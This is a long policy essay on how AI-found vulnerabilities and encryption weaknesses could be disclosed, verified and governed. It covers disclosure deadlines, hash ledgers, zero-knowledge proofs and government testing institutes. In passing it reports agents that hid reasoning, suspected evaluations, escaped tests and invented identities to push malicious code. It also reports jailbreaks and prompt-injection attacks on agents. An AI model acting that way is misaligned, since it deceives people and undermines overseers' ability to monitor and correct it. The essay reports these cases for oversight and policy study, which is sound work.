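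Announcing only that a finding exists does little harm if others would struggle to find it themselves, but a great deal if they could do so easily. Lorenc said that after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, Chainguard's team used a frontier AI model to find the same flaws that night. We have only Lorenc's word for this, and Chainguard also received the patch in confidence. But the claim is plausible, because PHP's code is public and searchers knew from the hint which program to examine. Moussouris writes, "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." A hint that AI has weakened some encryption method leaves far more to search, though official advice can narrow the search, as it did in December.

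Disclosing what a finding affects and how badly is often the most useful step for defenders, because they learn what to replace. It also shows attackers where to focus. For a weakness in encryption, early disclosure is usually worth the risk if a replacement is ready, but not if defenders have nothing to switch to.

The method is the part of a finding that helps attackers most. In the PHP case, the people preparing the repair needed it, so the finders had to share it with a limited group. For encryption in use, finders can withhold the method from the public until most systems have switched. Publishing the method in Anthropic's lattice papers did little for attackers, because no conceivable machine could carry out the attack on the current standards, and it let CIRG calculate how weak the threat was. As Knodel points out, even a computer-checked proof doesn't establish the security consequences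 that people attribute to it. Someone still has to work those out, and outsiders can't do that from an announcement.

For rivals, the order is partly reversed. They learn how far ahead the leader is from a bare announcement that a model has some impressive ability, and knowing this can make a race more dangerous. Publishing the method also makes the weaker team stronger. In the two-team example with public abilities, if the method raises the weaker team's ability from 0.4 to 1.2, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 70%.

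News of a danger affects a race differently from news of an ability. Both race models assume that everyone knows exactly how much risk comes with each level of safety, but real developers don't know this and may be too optimistic. When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had hidden its reasoning from a training system, other developers learned of a failure to look for in their own models. This gave them a reason to be more careful and very little help in catching up. A score showing that a model narrowly leads its rivals gives other developers a reason to hurry and doesn't show defenders anything they can fix.

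## Who could be told first, and how could outsiders check a secret finding?

Security researchers once argued over whether anyone should publish software flaws. Some held that publication teaches criminals how to exploit them. Others thought people can protect themselves only if they know about a flaw, and that makers fix flaws faster under public pressure. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes how the debate converged on compromises such as coordinated disclosure.

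### Deadlines for software flaws

A typical case has four steps.

1. The finder privately sends the maker a description of the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker gets a fixed time to repair it, typically 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens*.
3. The maker releases a patch.
4. The finder publishes the details. Best practice is to wait 30 days after the patch so that users can install it, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a post by a security company.

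If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows when Microsoft's 90-day deadline passed, two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft objected publicly, and Google later added a 14-day grace period for makers about to release a patch.

Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy sets shorter targets. The company aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. It may wait longer if the maintainer is making progress.

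AI strains this system because models find flaws faster than people can repair them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Its models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic could publish thousands of unpatched flaws if it enforced its deadlines strictly, but if it keeps granting extensions, the deadlines will stop putting pressure on anyone.

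Weak encryption fits the procedure even less well, since replacing it takes years.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that Congress choose an office within the US government to serve as a central coordinator, or clearinghouse, for reports. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. Working groups of government agencies, each led by one agency, would follow up on the noteworthy ones.

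A "dual-use capability" would trigger a report. O'Brien and colleagues take their definition from a 2023 executive order, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated hacking, and escaping human control through deception. A capability can qualify before anyone is hurt, so a weakness in widely used encryption would probably count, although it falls outside California's incident rules.

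Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought definitions like this were too vague. A company unsure what the definition covers may swamp the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid liability. Or it may report too little because it fears the law won't protect a report that falls outside the definition.

Once defenders have a report, governments can secure vulnerable systems, AI companies can restrict the model, and the companies that rent out computing power can tighten security and check that customers follow the rules. In one worked example, a company discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI developers use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. For an encryption weakness, the equivalent would be moving the most important systems to a new encryption method before anyone announces the problem.

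The proposal assumes that companies have good tests for these capabilities, but the AES episode gives some reason to doubt that. It also built on a reporting duty in the 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so its compulsory part would now need a new law.

Other proposals name different recipients. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes that developers send safety-critical information to other developers and civil society as well as government. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for a process in which developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Adding recipients makes it harder for any one of them to bury a report, but it also makes a leak more likely.

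### Routine reports on internal models

A clearinghouse handles exceptional findings, whereas Charnock and colleagues ask what a company should routinely reveal about the models it uses internally. Most of their suggestions carry some risk for the company.

| What the company reveals | Benefit | Risk | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a few public tests | Outsiders notice sudden jumps in ability | The tests are costly and hard to run reliably | Set a modest schedule |
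| Share of computing power used by internal models | Outsiders can judge how fast AI research is being automated | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Publish a rough summary, or tell only regulators |
| How internal models relate to public ones | Outsiders can infer what safety training a model had | Rivals learn of new models early | Tell regulators first and the public a little later |
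| The models' tasks, and how long they work unsupervised | Outsiders can estimate how serious an accident might be | Rivals learn working methods, and critics may object | Give the public a summary and trusted third parties the details |
| Safeguards, and how the company tested them | Outsiders gain some assurance that precautions exist | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn to evade them | Same |

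Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't fully protect a company's reputation, because regulators may still dislike what they read. This risk to the company is also one of the main reasons the public should want the reports.

Such a report would reveal that a private model was much better at breaking codes than any public one, but not the particular weaknesses it had found. Companies would still need a separate channel for reporting those.

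Dillon Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies should report safety tests from both before and after they add safeguards. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 70% of questions about making a pathogen before safeguards and to 1% afterwards. The 1% measures what ordinary customers can get, while the 70% is closer to what a thief could get by stealing the model and stripping out its safeguards, or what an employee could get from a helpful-only version. Either number alone is misleading, but Bowen and colleagues found that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

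### A panel of outside experts

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which assessed Anthropic's lattice results, is an example of a review panel outside government. It lists 21 members from universities and companies, who serve in a personal capacity. It offers advice on how to disclose a break in encryption, how to communicate with those affected, and how to prepare for future breaks.

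CIRG published its view two weeks after receiving the results, which was enough time to estimate the cost of the attack, partly with the help of AI models. But it has no known power to demand more than Anthropic sent, and it could only urge AI companies to share their failed attempts. Its statement also does not cover the undisclosed weaknesses that the government announced two days later.

The panel also has some ties to the company. Two members, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, co-wrote Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which came out four weeks before CIRG's statement. CIRG did not say which members had received the lattice results. Most people who can judge such work know some of those who produce it, and a shared paper isn't evidence of bias. Still, a panel that assesses a company's findings should publish its members' ties to that company,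 and CIRG's website listed only their main affiliations.

Those ties also help explain why CIRG's launch fed the rumors of November. Steve Weis, who announced the group on social media, worked at Anthropic. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Weis later wrote that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant the post as an announcement. By then speculation had spread so widely that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had posted that it knew of no specific, immediate threat. If CIRG had already been issuing routine statements for a year, one more would have attracted much less attention.

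### Evaluators under contract

Outside evaluators can get deeper access than a panel can. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

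In return, evaluators may accept limits on what they can say. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that this report, unlike the others on its website, needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The disclosure was useful because a reader of an approved report can't tell whether the company asked for changes.

Companies with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find flaws in their own systems, but confidentiality agreements similarly limited what they could share. A large bank might therefore have been unable to warn a small one that used the same software. Anthropic later relaxed the terms, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, praised the change and urged OpenAI to do the same in its own program. Tech Brew reports that an Anthropic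 spokeswoman said the partners themselves had originally requested the agreements, so the company under evaluation isn't always the one that wants secrecy.

A better contract could let the company keep control of the method while giving the evaluator the right to tell a regulator everything and, after a fixed time, to tell the public that it had found something serious.

### A fingerprint now, the document later

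A company can also keep a document secret but publish its hash, a fingerprint that outsiders can check against the document when the company releases it. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same hash, so the company can't alter the text unnoticed before then.

However, a hash can give away a short or predictable text. If a company hashed only the sentence "The weakness is in elliptic curves," an outsider could hash a few likely sentences and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it.

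Anthropic uses this method in its public ledger of software flaws, which held 7,349 hashes on November 2. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity and date of discovery after the report, then the name of the software and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries keep their hashes, which matters because a company that could delete entries might record many guesses and later display only the correct ones.

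A ledger doesn't force anyone to reveal the documents. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline then in its policy. The policy allows exceptions, so this wasn't necessarily a breach, but the ledger at least let outsiders count the late entries.

The ledger's dates also come from Anthropic's own records, and some are earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outsider can be sure only of the day someone else first saw or saved the hash. The hash shows that the company had the finding by that day, but the company might have had it for a year already. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published hashes of their reports on the encryption weaknesses, outsiders could one day have confirmed what the reports contained, but not that the companies had sent them "promptly."

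### Proving a finding without revealing it

The simplest way for a company to prove that it can break a code is to do so in a test set by an outsider. The outsider creates a new pair of keys and gives the company only the public key. If the company sends back the matching secret key, it must have a working attack, and the outsider has learned almost nothing about the method. This test works only if the attack is practical to carry out.

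A zero-knowledge proof can work even for an attack that nobody can run yet. It convinces others that someone has a valid proof of a claim without showing them the proof, as Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s. In a toy example from Trail of Bits, a program adds two secret numbers, and its owner publishes the answer, 5, with a mathematical certificate that the program ran and produced it. Anyone can check the certificate, but nobody can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

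Google used such a proof in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the computer's basic units), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. They wanted to warn people without giving attackers the method, so they kept secret the circuit, or sequence of operations, for a step that the attack repeats many times. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations. Google then published a certificate that the circuit had passed.

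The certificate covers only part of the announcement. According to Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), it shows that the team has a circuit that performs this step correctly within stated size limits. The estimate of 500,000 qubits also depends on assumptions about hardware, which readers have to judge in the usual way.

Seventeen days later, Trail of Bits published a false certificate that passed Google's checks. It was for an impossible circuit that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Keegan Ryan created it by exploiting mistakes in the checking program. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claim was unaffected. But anyone who accepts a zero-knowledge proof is trusting the software behind it, and Ryan found these mistakes only because Google had published its code.

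Google's secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published similar circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits needed about 1% more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Gidney explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the Google team had already described the key trick in a paper on a different problem, and Schrottenloher saw that it applied here.

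Gidney, who found the improvement at Google, now thinks the team should have published it. Announcing a result but keeping the method secret attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten for the answer. The first two objections apply to any announcement that withholds the method, though a proof makes them stronger because rivals know the claim is true. Gidney's conclusion is easier to accept for an attack that needs a machine nobody has built than for one that might run on today's computers.

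Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a proof of this kind for their December findings. Such a proof could let outsiders confirm that a weakness exists, but the companies would have to disclose what was weak, which they have so far avoided.

Anthropic describes a system, based on similar mathematics, that lets a developer commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. An evaluator could use it to check that the company had supplied the right model for testing. It wouldn't show whether anyone had tried hard enough to draw out what the model could do.

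### One finding under six arrangements

Suppose an unreleased model finds a weakness in a widely used public-key method. A well-funded attacker could exploit it with months of computing. A replacement exists, but most users need two to three years to adopt it. The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended and that the secret doesn't leak.

| Arrangement | After a day | After 90 days | After two years |
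|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only the company knows | Only the company knows | Only the company and any rediscoverers know |
| Software-style deadline | Makers of the main products know the method | Everyone knows the method, and few have switched | Everyone knows the method, and many have switched |
| Clearinghouse | The coordinator has the report | Key agencies and companies know what to replace | The public knows what to replace |
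| Outside panel | A few experts have the method | The public has the experts' assessment | The public may also have the method |
| Fingerprint alone | The public sees a string of characters | The public still sees only the string | Anyone can check the published document against it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company is still preparing the proof | Everyone can confirm the weakness | Others have probably worked out the method |

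The 90-day deadline works badly here because attackers get the method near the start of the migration. The clearinghouse gives the most important defenders an early start, but ordinary users have to trust the coordinator to tell them in time. A panel can inform the public sooner. A fingerprint doesn't help anyone defend a system, but it takes almost no effort and a company can combine it with any other arrangement.

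A combination would probably work best. The company could send its report to a coordinator on the first day and publish a hash of the report. A panel could spend the next few weeks checking the claim. Once critical systems had started to switch, the coordinator could announce which method was weak. The company would publish the attack itself after most users had switched.

The handling of the December weaknesses followed part of this plan, but nobody has announced a review by an outside panel. The companies have also set no date for publishing what they found, whereas a software maker that receives a report knows its deadline.

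## Could governments do the research instead of companies?

A clearinghouse or an expert panel can respond only to what a company sends it. A government that did the research itself would not have to wait for the company, but its independence would depend on the kind of research. It can spend a few weeks testing a company's model, which requires access to that model, or train a rival model in a state laboratory, which requires tens of thousands of chips and people who know how to use them.

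### From testing models to building them

The simplest form of government research is an institute whose scientists test company models, usually before release. O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress in 2024 to fund the US AI Safety Institute so that agencies could run their own evaluations, or audit or take part in the companies' evaluations. Delaney and Acharya want government testing to begin earlier, while companies are still using a model internally. They argue that policymakers are "flying blind" because they can't track the abilities emerging inside companies.

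An intelligence agency could do the research instead, and would bring secret knowledge to it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out a form of public-key encryption by 1973, three years before academics published the idea. People with that background can judge whether an AI-made attack on a cipher is new and what resources it would take to carry out. Delaney and Acharya say that no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against other states. They were arguing that agencies should help companies protect their models, but the same expertise would help an agency guard a code-breaking method. The theft of the NSA's hacking tools is a reason not to rely too heavily on that expertise.

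National laboratories have secret expertise and large computers. The US Department of Energy's laboratories design nuclear weapons, and since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear specialists to test its models. The company can't do this well alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous answer is classified. In November 2025 an executive order created the Genesis Mission, which is to build AI models for science on the laboratories' computers. The mission is meant to speed up discovery in fields such as energy and materials, but laboratories with strong models of their own could also study dangerous capabilities without asking a company.

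Some people want the state to go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. The commission's reason was competition with China, and understanding dangers before they spread was at most a side benefit.

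CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a multinational project. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to do research that none could easily afford alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an AI equivalent in the New York Times in 2017, arguing that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to work on them for the public good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes the version that best fits dangerous capabilities, an international AI safety project with large computing resources and access to companies' advanced models. Ho and his colleagues cautioned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that companies might refuse to share their models for security reasons.

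CERN would also be hard to copy because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. This suits particle physics, but if a laboratory under the same rule found a way to break widely used encryption, it would have to tell everyone. If its members dropped the rule, they would have to agree on who could hear of such a discovery, and many of them run intelligence services that would like to use it. So far, governments have used the CERN name for a more modest kind of project. In February 2025 the European Commission described a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centers as akin to a CERN for AI. Companies and scientists would share the centers' computing power and choose their own research.

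Governments can also pay independent scientists to do the research. In 2020, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University called for a national research cloud because academics could no longer afford the computing power needed for leading AI research. The US began a pilot version in January 2024. Independent scientists can do research that developers have no commercial reason to do, but they normally get a model only when the public does, so they can rarely find out what it can do before its release.

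### What Britain has built

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most developed of the testing institutes. The government set it up in November 2023, after giving its predecessor £100 million. It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its parent department, DSIT, says in its annual report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

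These agreements are voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it one. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. If a company offered its model 30 days before release, as the American voluntary framework allows, a 17-day delay would use up more than half of the testing time.

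The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on another country's companies. The developers had agreed to give Britain access, but their own government could still interrupt it. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and AISI signed cooperation agreements with Germany and Australia in 2026. Sharing results can save these institutes work, but it doesn't help them get access if none of them has it.

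AISI publishes much of what it learns. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes its tests of safeguards. The testers looked for a "universal jailbreak," a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. They found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time this took rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. AISI also found that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months.

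A government tester can also compare companies, which no company is well placed to do. In 2026 AISI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones at hacking. Two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer needs an estimate of this gap to decide how long to keep a finding secret.

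### A December warning about monitoring

On December 2, 2026, AISI published its most important recent result, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. AI models now often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Developers can't guarantee that an agent will behave as intended, so they use monitors to catch and block harmful actions. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes while planning, or both. A model is monitorable to the extent that monitors would catch its undesirable behavior.

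Reading an agent's reasoning text works only if the text reveals its plan, and testing a monitor before release is useful only if the agent behaves as it would in real use. In May, after interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues described in *Loss of Oversight* how conditions like these might erode. AISI then tracked such conditions in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

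*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The model may have behaved just as well without this suspicion, but its good behavior in those cases is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that never considered the possibility.

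AISI, a state body, used early access to make this finding about dangerous capabilities and published it within months, and the finding is unwelcome news for every developer. It also adds to the companies' own reports, because AISI used models from more than one company and had begun tracking the problem before these models existed. Anthropic had already said that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested more often than its other recent models did, so on that point AISI confirmed and measured a known problem.

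### When the testers' agents got out

Moving dangerous research into government does not make it safe. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had misbehaved during its hacking tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in tests that involved real external systems. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account of the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, the agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

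The cause was AISI's reasonable decision to give the agents internet access. A real attacker would have it, and a test without it might have understated what the models could do. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. Most testing resumed around October 1, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that protects the country's networks.

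OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test the month before AISI's disclosure, so the institute's record was no better or worse than the industry's. A government laboratory that makes such a mistake faces embarrassment and questions from legislators, which may be a weaker reason to be careful than the lawsuit and lost customers a company might face. AISI did, however, publish the incident and stop the tests.

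### What the United States has built

American capacity is spread across several agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had committed. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

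Much less is known about what the NSA does with its own or borrowed AI models. In a December 2 statement quoted in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the government credited AI companies with the discoveries that affect encryption now in use. The NSA may have already known of the weaknesses, or may have been running similar searches. As the country's main code-breaking agency, it has probably tried the best available models on the standards it recommends, but that is a guess.

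On October 4, President Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's work on AI and reports to him and his chief of staff (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Trump did not say at the time what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

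The Super Intelligence Force has so far mostly organized other people's work, although its name suggests a national research program. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It also plans a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

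| Body | Main work | Known resources | Can it demand an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests models, publishes research, funds outside scientists | More than 100 technical staff; its forerunner got £100 million in 2023 | No |
| CAISI (US) | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | Its predecessor got up to $10 million in 2024 | No |
| NSA (US) | Breaks and protects codes; decides which models the framework covers | Secret | Not under the voluntary framework |
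| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinates agencies and advises the president | Four leaders, all with other government jobs | Powers not stated at its launch |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Builds AI for science | The computers of the national laboratories | No, but it can study its own models |

The main reason for preferring a government to a private evaluator is often its power to compel access to models, but neither Britain nor the US has written that power into law. The EU has come closer, since Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. It is doubtful whether this power covers a model that has never gone on the market, for the same reason that it is doubtful whether the reporting duty does.

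### Can a government find what a company missed?

Governments can do this research, and the US government has. In 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that feeds the agent malicious instructions, and the attack worked about half the time, despite other protections that had seemed to make the flaws harmless. An attacker could have taken over the computer session the agent was using and impersonated its user on other sites. OpenAI, which published an account of the episode, said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

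The British experience is similar. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also got around the safeguards of every system it tested, and the developers had presumably tried to do so first. Outside testers try different attacks and have no stake in the safeguards.

Governments can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published a study of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

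All of these are flaws in models the testers had access to. The encryption findings came from models nobody outside the companies could use, and the AES episode suggests that an institute with two weeks and a list of other abilities to check could easily have missed them.

A hypothetical example shows how much access matters. Suppose a company uses five models internally, each with ten serious problems, and its own tests find six of the ten in each model, leaving 20 undetected in total. It gives a government institute access to one model, and the institute finds two of the four problems the company missed there, so 18 remain. If the institute could find all four, 16 would remain. If it were no better at testing but had access to all five models, only ten would remain. Better testing helps, but access to more models helps more, and that access depends on the company or on a law.

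A state laboratory with its own model would avoid this limit, but only if the model were nearly as good as the companies'. With a weaker model, the laboratory would mostly rediscover what the companies already knew.

### Pay and computing power

AISI pays its technical staff less than industry does, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still recruited them effectively. Some people accept lower pay to work on a public problem or to see models from several companies. The lower pay becomes a bigger problem over time, because developers would like to hire testers who have learned how several leading models fail.

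Computing power is a harder problem to solve. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government that can afford only cheap tests may therefore wrongly report that a danger is absent, and officials may believe the report.

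Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. The developer xAI started its first Colossus data center in 2024 with about 100,000 broadly comparable ones, and companies have built much larger centers since. Testing takes far less computing than training, so a machine like Isambard-AI is still useful for studying open-weight models. Its size hardly matters for closed models, because testers usually work through the company's servers and are limited by how much computing time the company will give away or the government will pay for.

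### Motives and political direction

A public institute's greatest advantage is probably that it has nothing to sell. It gains little by exaggerating a model's power to impress investors or by hiding a failed safeguard. On November 30, 2026, AISI's directors published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The same day, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view, which few companies would advertise, that current safety methods have "significant limitations," with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

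The timing also shows another kind of motive. Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI that day, and the institute's warning supported his call. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it can't be wholly independent of ministers. This is no reason to doubt the warning, which fits the technical report that followed two days later. But it is unclear how prominently the institute could have published the opposite conclusion that week.

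The American case is clearer. When CAISI released its DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as showing that American AI dominates. The tests may have been fair, but the center chose to test a Chinese rival when the administration wanted evidence against it. Curi describes an administration divided between officials who quietly encourage some oversight, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and others who fear that it would slow companies down. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who belongs to the second group, will build the task force's reporting system. He may build a good one, but a government that wants to win a race has a reason, as a company does, not to look too hard for findings that would slow its own side.

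Countries without a leading developer have less at stake in the AI race. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain can be an "honest broker" because AISI is not a product of either AI superpower. They want the institute to put more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access, such as developing ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what agents do. This would make the institute harder to shut out, but would also give it less access to private capability findings.

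### Slowness, and the risk of speeding things up

Large public projects take a long time. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. The Super Intelligence Force has a much tighter schedule of 120 days, but that still runs until February 12, 2027. If the length of task that models can handle still doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, it will grow by almost half in those 120 days. Governments can move faster. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months, largely because it hired testers and borrowed models instead of building its own.

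The most serious objection is to a state program that trains its own frontier models. It would be another competitor, backed by government money, and rival governments would see it as a military threat whatever its stated purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) warns that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be too large to hide and would push China to respond, perhaps with sabotage. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to greater enmity between the teams, which leads both to take fewer precautions.

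Supporters of a national project can answer that the race is already under way and that a state could impose stricter security than companies do. This is more persuasive if the project replaces the companies' efforts rather than adding to them. The US commission called for a program to race toward general intelligence, which is close to the opposite of a program to find dangers early.

A testing institute adds much less to the race because it trains no frontier model. It still does some harm, because developers can use good tests to improve a model as well as to check it, and AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. That harm seems small compared with the benefit of having many testers use the same tools. A government that wants to know what private models can do would probably learn more from a legal right to test them during internal use than from a laboratory of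 its own, and for much less money.

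## Can a government forbid a company to publish a finding?

US law gives officials clear power to impose secrecy on people who apply for patents on sensitive inventions, people who know how to build nuclear weapons, and contractors doing secret work. A company that uses its own money and staff to find a weakness in encryption belongs to none of these groups, so officials have mostly had to ask such companies not to publish.

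### Secrecy orders on patents

To get a patent, an inventor normally has to let the government publish how the invention works. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 makes an exception. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who violates one risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors may petition to have an order lifted, but the patent office forwards the petition to a defense agency to decide.

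Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and only two were for the NSA. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent secrecy, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so 356 orders affect about six in every 10,000 applications.

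Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to pay for. Orders on private inventors are rarer and have a weaker legal basis. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 new ones that year and called them constitutionally suspect, because they restrain the speech of people who never agreed to secrecy. Courts have hardly tested them. One couple's free-speech challenge failed because a judge found that they lacked standing (the right to bring the claim), and the government settled the rest of the case for $63,000 (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The patent office is not much of a check either. One of its officials told Inventors Digest that he knew of no case where it had rejected an agency's recommendation.

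An AI company can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. It would have little reason to try to patent an attack on a cipher, since nobody can patent pure mathematics and the company doesn't want to sell the attack.

### The cryptographers of 1978

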